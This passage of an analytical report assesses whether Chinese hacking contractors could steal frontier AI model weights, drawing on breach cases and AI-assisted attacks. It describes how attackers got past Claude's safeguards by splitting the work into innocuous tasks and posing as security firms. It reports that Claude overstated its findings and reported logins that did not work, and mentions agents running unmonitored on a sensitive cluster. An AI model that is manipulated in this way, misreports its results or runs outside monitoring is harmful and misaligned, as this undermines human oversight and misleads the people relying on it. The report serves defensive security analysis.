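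The Board harshly criticised Microsoft's defences, saying that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud providers used controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it changed such keys by hand, and it stopped changing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft may therefore have been poorly defended in a central area despite its size and wealth, so the breach is weaker evidence of what the group could do against a company that had managed its keys properly.

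The US State Department discovered the theft before Microsoft did. It had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had given false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway. They told Microsoft on 16 June 2023, and Microsoft took another ten days to work out that someone was forging tokens. An AI developer can't count on its customers to notice that its weights have been stolen, because copying weights leaves nothing unusual in any customer's account.

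When Microsoft cancelled the key, Storm-0558 almost immediately went back to phishing. Someone who had seen only those emails might have taken the group for a low-end contractor, so a group's methods are a poor guide to its skill.

Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000. Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to it with the group behind Operation Aurora, which hacked Google, and with the 2011 theft from RSA, a security company. The RSA thieves took secret keys used to generate login codes on SecurID tokens, which tens of millions of people used. The Aurora group wanted to know where the source code for logins was, which engineers worked on it and how companies managed their keys. If one organisation did all this, it has pursued the same kind of target for more than a decade. A provincial police bureau that buys mailboxes by the piece would be very unlikely to fund such a long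 effort, though a ministry could pay a company to do it.

The Board names no company. Microsoft noticed slight overlaps between Storm-0558 and APT31, a group whose members the United States has tied to an MSS front company in Wuhan, but it is highly confident that the two groups are separate.

### F5 and BRICKSTORM

F5 is an American company whose equipment directs and protects internet traffic for many large organisations. In October 2025 it announced that a state-backed intruder had kept long-term access to the systems F5 uses to develop BIG-IP, its main product. The intruder took some of the source code, along with information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 found the intrusion in August, and the US Justice Department let it delay the announcement.

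F5 did not say which state was responsible. Bloomberg reported that investigators suspected China, and that the intruders entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet. If that date is right, they were inside for up to about 20 months. Outside reviewers found no sign that the intruders had altered F5's products. Altering them could have done much more harm than the theft, because it might have given the intruders a way into thousands of customers at once.

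Press reports also connected the intrusion to BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives an intruder lasting access to a machine. The month before, Google had described BRICKSTORM intrusions at law firms, technology companies and software providers. The intruders had gone undetected for an average of 393 days. They often hid on equipment that can't run ordinary monitoring software, such as the servers that manage a company's virtual machines. In many cases Google couldn't tell how they had got in, because the victim had deleted the relevant logs before anyone looked.

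That average can replace a guess in the earlier calculation about copying a 2-terabyte model, which assumed that defenders have a 1% chance of finding the intruder each day. If the daily chance is constant, an average of 393 days implies a chance of about 0.25%. A thief who needed 185 days to copy the model at 1 megabit per second would then have about a 62% chance of finishing before being discovered, rather than 16%.

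This is too favourable to the thief for most frontier developers, because steady copying from a monitored server is easier to notice than a quiet backdoor on a neglected one. But the figure suggests that a slow transfer isn't a reliable defence unless somebody is watching for it, and that developers should keep their logs for well over a year.

Google attributes the BRICKSTORM intrusions mainly to a group it calls UNC5221. Other companies sometimes equate this group with Silk Typhoon, the label that covers Xu Zewei's alleged attacks on Exchange servers, but Google does not. If the other companies are right, a contractor could be behind some of the BRICKSTORM activity, but there is no public evidence that one was involved in the F5 breach.

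### The attempts on SentinelOne

SentinelOne, the security company that analysed i-Soon's leaked files, has been a target itself. In 2025 it reported that Chinese hackers had probed its internet-facing servers in October 2024, apparently to prepare for later attacks. In early 2025 it also discovered that intruders had used ShadowPad malware to break into a company that handled its employees' computers. Intruders who control such a supplier could in theory tamper with a laptop before a new employee receives it.

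SentinelOne checked its network, software and equipment and found no sign of a break-in. It has a commercial interest in reporting that, but it also had little need to disclose the attempts. The same wave of activity targeted more than 70 organisations between July 2024 and March 2025, and many of them were broken into.

A contractor may have been involved. SentinelOne saw loose overlaps between the hackers who scanned its servers and UNC5174, a hacker who Google's Mandiant unit believes breaks into networks for the MSS as a contractor. So the one failure in the table is among the cases with the best evidence of a contractor. But it is weak evidence of contractors' limits, because scanning takes little effort and SentinelOne may have noticed the hackers before they had properly started.

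### Two reasons why contractors are missing

Chinese groups have taken source code or keys from Google, Microsoft and RSA, and probably from F5. No government has publicly named a contractor in any of these cases. The state may keep its best work in-house, or contractors may have done some of this work and not yet been identified or publicly named.

The first explanation fits what is known about incentives. Storm-0558's patience and narrow interest in login systems are what one would expect from salaried hackers whose customer doesn't need results every month. Microsoft thinks the group limited the number of mailboxes it opened to avoid attention. By contrast, Chengdu 404's hackers allegedly attacked a charity with ransomware in their spare time, and a ministry would be unlikely to want that from the people who steal keys for it.

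The second explanation is stronger than it may look, because attributing an intrusion to a company takes much more evidence than attributing it to a country. An investigator can often recognise a group from its malware, servers and working hours. Naming the company requires connecting those servers to a real person and then finding out who pays that person, which usually takes a leak, an informant or an email address that a hacker used carelessly. Victims have little reason to go that far, since they need to get the intruders out whoever employs them.

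Governments do go that far, but slowly.

| Activity | When it happened | Company named publicly | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data from Siemens | 2015 | Boyusec, 2017 | 2 years |
| Break-ins at firms that run other companies' computers | From 2014 | Huaying Haitai, 2018 | 4 years |
| Exchange server attacks | Early 2021 | Powerock, 2025 | 4½ years |
| Attack on Sophos firewalls | 2020 | Sichuan Silence, 2024 | 4½ years |
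| QTFY's early scanning | 2018 | Nanjing Xinjiuwei, 2026 | 8 years |

The true average must be longer, because the table leaves out every case in which nobody has named a company yet. F5 announced its breach only 14 months ago, and Storm-0558's forged tokens came to light three and a half years ago. Even if contractors carried out both intrusions, it would be normal for them not to have been publicly named yet. But seventeen years is a long time for a contractor to stay hidden, so the lack of a name in the Google case is modest evidence for the in-house explanation.

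Several groups that outsiders once knew only by a number have turned out to work through companies. APT3 was Boyusec, a firm in Guangzhou. APT10's members worked for Huaying Haitai in Tianjin, alongside the local MSS bureau. APT31 and APT40 had front companies. Other hackers were soldiers. US prosecutors charged five PLA officers in 2014 with hacking American industrial companies, and four more in 2020 over the theft of data on about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Given this record, it would not be surprising if some of Storm-0558's members worked for a company. But that company might be a front, in which case its involvement would be little evidence of what the MSS could buy on the open market.

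The public record over-represents careless hackers, which also makes it hard to tell the two explanations apart. If China's best intruders were split evenly between contractors and the MSS, and none of them made mistakes, the record would look much as it does now.

Accusers may also know more than they publish. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have named the Chinese organisations they accuse of distillation, while Google has described similar activity without naming anyone. Google may be less sure who was responsible, or it may have commercial or legal reasons for withholding names.

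The MSS or the PLA very likely directed the theft at Microsoft and, if China was responsible for it, the one at F5. Contractors may well have supplied some of the people, servers or malware. An independent firm is much less likely to have planned either theft alone and found a buyer afterwards.

### Code and keys are easier to carry than weights

Even if contractors had done all of this, it would not show that they can steal a frontier model, because nearly everything taken in these cases was small. The next table shows how long each kind of data would take to copy out at 1 megabit per second, the tightest limit considered earlier. The sizes of the key, the emails and the source code are rough assumptions.

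| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key | 2 kilobytes | Under a fiftieth of a second |
| 60,000 emails of 100 kilobytes each | 6 gigabytes | 13 hours |
| Source code for a large product | 20 gigabytes | 2 days |
| The data taken from Siemens | 407 gigabytes | 38 days |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 185 days |

US prosecutors said in 2017 that hackers from the contractor Boyusec had stolen passwords from Siemens, the German engineering company, and then, in 2015, about 407 gigabytes of data on its energy, technology and transport businesses. That is about a fifth of the size of the 2-terabyte model. If the developer also kept a heavily compressed version, at half a byte per parameter, that version would be only 500 gigabytes. A contractor has therefore apparently already moved nearly that much data out of a large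 company. However, Siemens probably had no strict limit on outgoing traffic in 2015, and its business files were presumably spread over many ordinary servers.

Besides differing in size, model weights don't have to be as widely available as source code or email. Hundreds or thousands of programmers need to read a product's source code every day, so it has to be on machines they use, and a thief who takes over one of those machines may not need to break into anything else. Email has to be available from hotels and phones.

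A signing key is the closest comparison in this respect, because hardly anyone should be able to read it. Storm-0558 got one from Microsoft, which is the strongest evidence that a Chinese group can obtain something a technology company has deliberately locked away. But a key is small enough to end up in a log or a forgotten backup by accident, and Microsoft's since-abandoned theory was that this one had leaked into a crash dump. Two terabytes of weights couldn't end up there unnoticed. While the theft remains unexplained, we can't rule out that the group found a key someone had exposed by accident.

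Stolen keys and code could still help with a theft of weights. With a key to the developer's login system, an intruder could pose as an employee who is allowed to read the weights. Details of F5's unfixed flaws could help a thief break into any company that uses its equipment. Either would make the earlier stages of the theft easier, but the last stage would be just as hard.

These cases are more directly relevant to a developer's research secrets. Training code and experiment notes are about as large as the material taken from Google and F5, and researchers need them every day. A Chinese group that can steal that material can probably steal a developer's code and notes too. This gives Beijing another reason to go after ideas first if it has to choose.

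### The failures nobody publishes

Of the five targets in the first table, four suffered a serious loss and one apparently didn't. That 80% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Chinese groups succeed, because a company that loses its source code may have a legal duty to tell investors or customers, while one that blocks an attack usually has no reason to disclose it.

Suppose companies publish half of the serious thefts they discover and one in fifty of the serious attempts they stop. Four published thefts would then imply eight discovered thefts, and one published failure would imply fifty stopped attempts, so the success rate would be 8 out of 58, or about 14%. These publication rates are invented, but almost any plausible ones would put the success rate well below 80%.

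Undiscovered thefts cause an error in the other direction, because victims can't publish them. The intruders at F5 reportedly went unnoticed for well over a year, and Microsoft might have taken much longer to find the forged tokens if the State Department had bought a cheaper licence. If another eight thefts remained undiscovered, the success rate in the example would rise to 16 out of 66, or 24%.

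Companies don't always publish the thefts they know about, either. Kurtz thought the Aurora attackers had got into at least 30 companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google was the only one to confirm that it was a victim and publicly blame China. Disclosure rules are stricter now, so it would be harder for that many companies to stay quiet. But a developer that had lost its best model would have strong reasons to say as little as the law allowed, and the government might ask it to delay disclosure, as it did with F5. The lack of any public case of stolen frontier weights is therefore fairly good evidence that such thefts are not common, but weaker evidence that none has ever happened.

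## Does AI raise what a contractor can do?

i-Soon had perhaps five to fifteen people who could break into a network. AI agents, which are language models that run tools and act on the results, might let such a firm take on jobs far beyond its staff. So far they have clearly helped small teams attack more organisations and exploit newly published flaws sooner, and there is fair evidence that they help find zero-days. There is much less evidence that they can work quietly for months inside a network whose owner is watching, which a theft of model weights may require.

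### The 2025 campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the group in September 2025 and considers it Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

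The hackers chose the targets and made a few later decisions, such as when to move from scanning to attacking and what data to copy out. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

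To get past Claude's safeguards, the hackers broke the attack into tasks that looked harmless and said they worked for legitimate security companies, which would be almost true of a contractor's staff. But Anthropic names no contractor or government agency, so the case doesn't show that a private firm was involved. Anthropic also describes the group as well-resourced, which doesn't sound much like i-Soon.

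Claude often overstated what it had found, reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. So somebody had to check everything, which would be harder for a firm with few skilled hackers than for a well-resourced group.

If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, ten capable intruders could in theory cover the tactical work of 50 to 100, which approaches the headcount of an OC4 operation. This estimate is generous because Anthropic estimated a share of the work, not the number of people Claude replaced, and the part left to humans includes the decisions that need the most experience. An AI model also doesn't supply the people who recruit insiders or the state that can intercept communications, both of which RAND's OC4 team has.

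The technical barrier to copying this approach is fairly low. The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools and wrote software to connect Claude to them. i-Soon's platform for automating break-ins was probably built in much the same way, so a similar firm could plausibly do the same. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that skill at orchestrating AI now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

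### Students looking for zero-days

A later case is closer to the contractor market. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at Qi Anxin, which invested in i-Soon. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't say who, if anyone, paid for it.

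The group had Claude search for flaws in network appliances around the clock. Claude reverse-engineered the appliances' software, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed in its lab several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and it had working exploits for several families of appliances. It tried to exploit foreign governments' appliances, but Anthropic describes these only as attempts.

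This is the best evidence that AI can give a small team something that i-Soon had to buy. But a "possible" zero-day may be a false alarm, especially when the model tends to produce exaggerated findings. The students may also have been unusually talented, in which case their results don't show what an average contractor could do with the same tools.

The group's thefts were less impressive than its research. It targeted about 50 organisations and took student records from an education company and citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic says the hands-on intrusions were all inside China, so an automated workflow may have collected the citizen records. None of the hacking operations in the report depended on an entirely new technique.

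### Models that no developer can switch off

Anthropic could ban both groups because they were using its service. Hackers can avoid a ban by running an open-weight model themselves, and they don't need their own computers to do it. In September 2026, Google reported that China-linked hackers were running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into, which gave them the victims' computing power and reduced outside monitoring (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*).

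An intruder at an AI developer might want to run an agent on the developer's own AI chips, since there are plenty of them and the agent wouldn't need to keep contacting an outside model. The developer ought to notice this, but it might not do so quickly, since Anthropic has already failed to notice its own agents running unmonitored on a sensitive cluster.

Open models are months behind the best closed models at hacking. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has since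 widened.

Safeguards on these models are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the earlier open models. Anyone with the weights can often train a model to stop refusing.

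The cost is also small for a contractor. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. i-Soon's lowest price for a mailbox would pay for more than 200 such runs with GLM-5.2.

### More attempts, mostly on old weaknesses

Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that AI made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Newsweek reported on 5 December that the FBI had warned of AI-enabled campaigns targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

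These reports are good evidence that AI increases the number of attacks, but weak evidence about hardened targets, because an organisation that has dealt with familiar weaknesses should stop most of these attempts. As with human contractors, making many attempts helps an attacker little if the same barrier stops them all.

One criminal group's attacks on AI companies came close to testing this question. According to Anthropic, the Russian-speaking group got the keys to several developers' models by tricking an AI supplier's automated testing system. It then used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The group apparently wanted to use the model, which should be easier than getting its weights.

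AI-assisted criminals have had more success moving large amounts of data. Hackers whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte, about half the size of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example, from a technology provider. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the provider limited outgoing traffic.

### From published fix to working exploit

AI also shortens the time between a vendor publishing a fix and hackers exploiting the flaw. A fix shows which part of a program has changed, so an attacker can often work out what was wrong with the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working exploits for six recent versions for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker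 to read files and steal saved passwords.

That is about a tenth of RAND's lowest price for a zero-day. Exploits like these are also worth less because they stop working once the victim updates, but they work much as a zero-day would against someone who hasn't received the fix.

Google says attackers now use AI systems to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack without human involvement (quoted in Mancini, 2026, *Google*). QTFY was already exploiting some flaws in the month they became public, long before such systems existed. AI could let weaker contractors work that fast.

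### Can an AI agent stay hidden?

The best-documented tests of AI on whole networks have no defenders. In AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", nobody monitors for intrusions and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. Each model gets ten runs, starting with access to the network, to complete 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

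The strongest models have since gone much further. On 1 December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which AISI had planted no flaw. The models presumably had to find a real flaw, so this is also evidence that AI can discover zero-days. If open models stay six to seven months behind, contractors could run something similar on their own computers by the summer of 2027, but AISI warns that the past gap doesn't show whether open models will match the latest jumps.

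The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks. In February 2026, the best models could do tasks that take a person about three hours, a length that had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. One model's figure rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process five times as much text. If the trend continues, then sometime between the end of 2027 and late 2028 models will be able to do a task that takes a person a working month (160 hours), though that wouldn't show that they could do it undetected.

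Evidence from real attacks suggests that AI agents are noisy. In November 2026 Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that such tools gain speed at the expense of stealth and leave obvious traces. In the 2025 Claude campaign, the agents sent several requests a second at their peak. The hackers then seem to have handed their access to other teams for the longer operations, which suggests that they didn't trust Claude with that work.

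AI can help attackers avoid some kinds of detection. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's 2026 report had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. This would weaken a defence that looks for known programs such as ShadowPad. It would do less against a list of approved software or an alert for unusual transfers, since neither depends on recognising the malware.

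AI agents can partly make up for being easier to detect by working faster. Suppose that human hackers need 90 days to reach the weights and have a 1% chance of being discovered each day, while AI agents need three days but have a 5% chance each day. These figures are invented. The table shows the chance of copying the 2-terabyte model before anyone notices, assuming that both are skilled enough to reach the weights.

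| Outgoing speed | People throughout | AI throughout | AI gets in, people copy quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 40% | 85% | 86% |
| 10 megabits per second | 34% | 33% | 71% |
| 1 megabit per second | 6% | Under 0.01% | 13% |

The fast and noisy approach is much better for the thief when there is no tight limit on outgoing data, but it is hopeless under the tightest limit, because three days of fast work are followed by six months of noisy copying. The mixed approach does best at every speed, and it resembles what the hackers seem to have done in 2025. AI could therefore help a contractor even if it never becomes able to stay hidden, as long as the contractor or its state customer has people who can.

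### Does the developers' head start help?

AI developers have the strongest models first, so they can look for flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 came out in August. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already described in June how far open models had caught up. Even so, defenders can fix a lot of software in a few months.

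Vendors have been fixing flaws at a record rate. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large vendors now fix hundreds in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month. In early November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. That may be because defenders' head start was working, or because attackers did not need new flaws while the old ones still worked. The second explanation would fit the NCSC's report three weeks later.

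A fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it helps attackers find the flaw. Suppose a defender's model finds a firewall flaw on day 0, the vendor publishes a fix on day 60, and attackers use AI to turn the fix into an exploit on day 62. Without the fix, the attackers' own models would have found the flaw around day 200.

| Owner installs the fix | Day of installation | Time exposed to the exploit |
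|---|---|---|
| Within 1 day | 61 | None |
| After 30 days | 90 | 28 days |
| After 120 days | 180 | 118 days |

All three owners install the fix before attackers would have found the flaw themselves, but two of them are exposed for weeks or months. The slowest owner is worse off over those 180 days than if nobody had found the flaw. It may still gain in the long run, because without the early discovery it would have faced a zero-day from day 200, with no fix to install. The head start therefore helps organisations that patch quickly but can hurt those that patch late, as many owners of edge devices do.

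A frontier developer should be among the faster organisations to install security fixes. It can also follow the NCSC's advice to expose fewer machines to the internet, which helps even before a fix exists. Its suppliers and phone companies may be much slower to install fixes, as may employees on their home routers. AI could make it easier for contractors to break into all of these and supply the logins and background information a state team would want, without making the developer's model weights much easier to reach.

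Developers can also use their models to monitor their own networks. A model can read far more logs than a security team can, which should make a slow theft riskier. But the NCSC's Dave Chismon has warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something in the victim's network, but a defender's agent could cost the company a great deal by wrongly shutting down a training cluster. A developer may therefore want a person to approve any drastic response, and that delay would matter most if a thief could copy the weights in hours.
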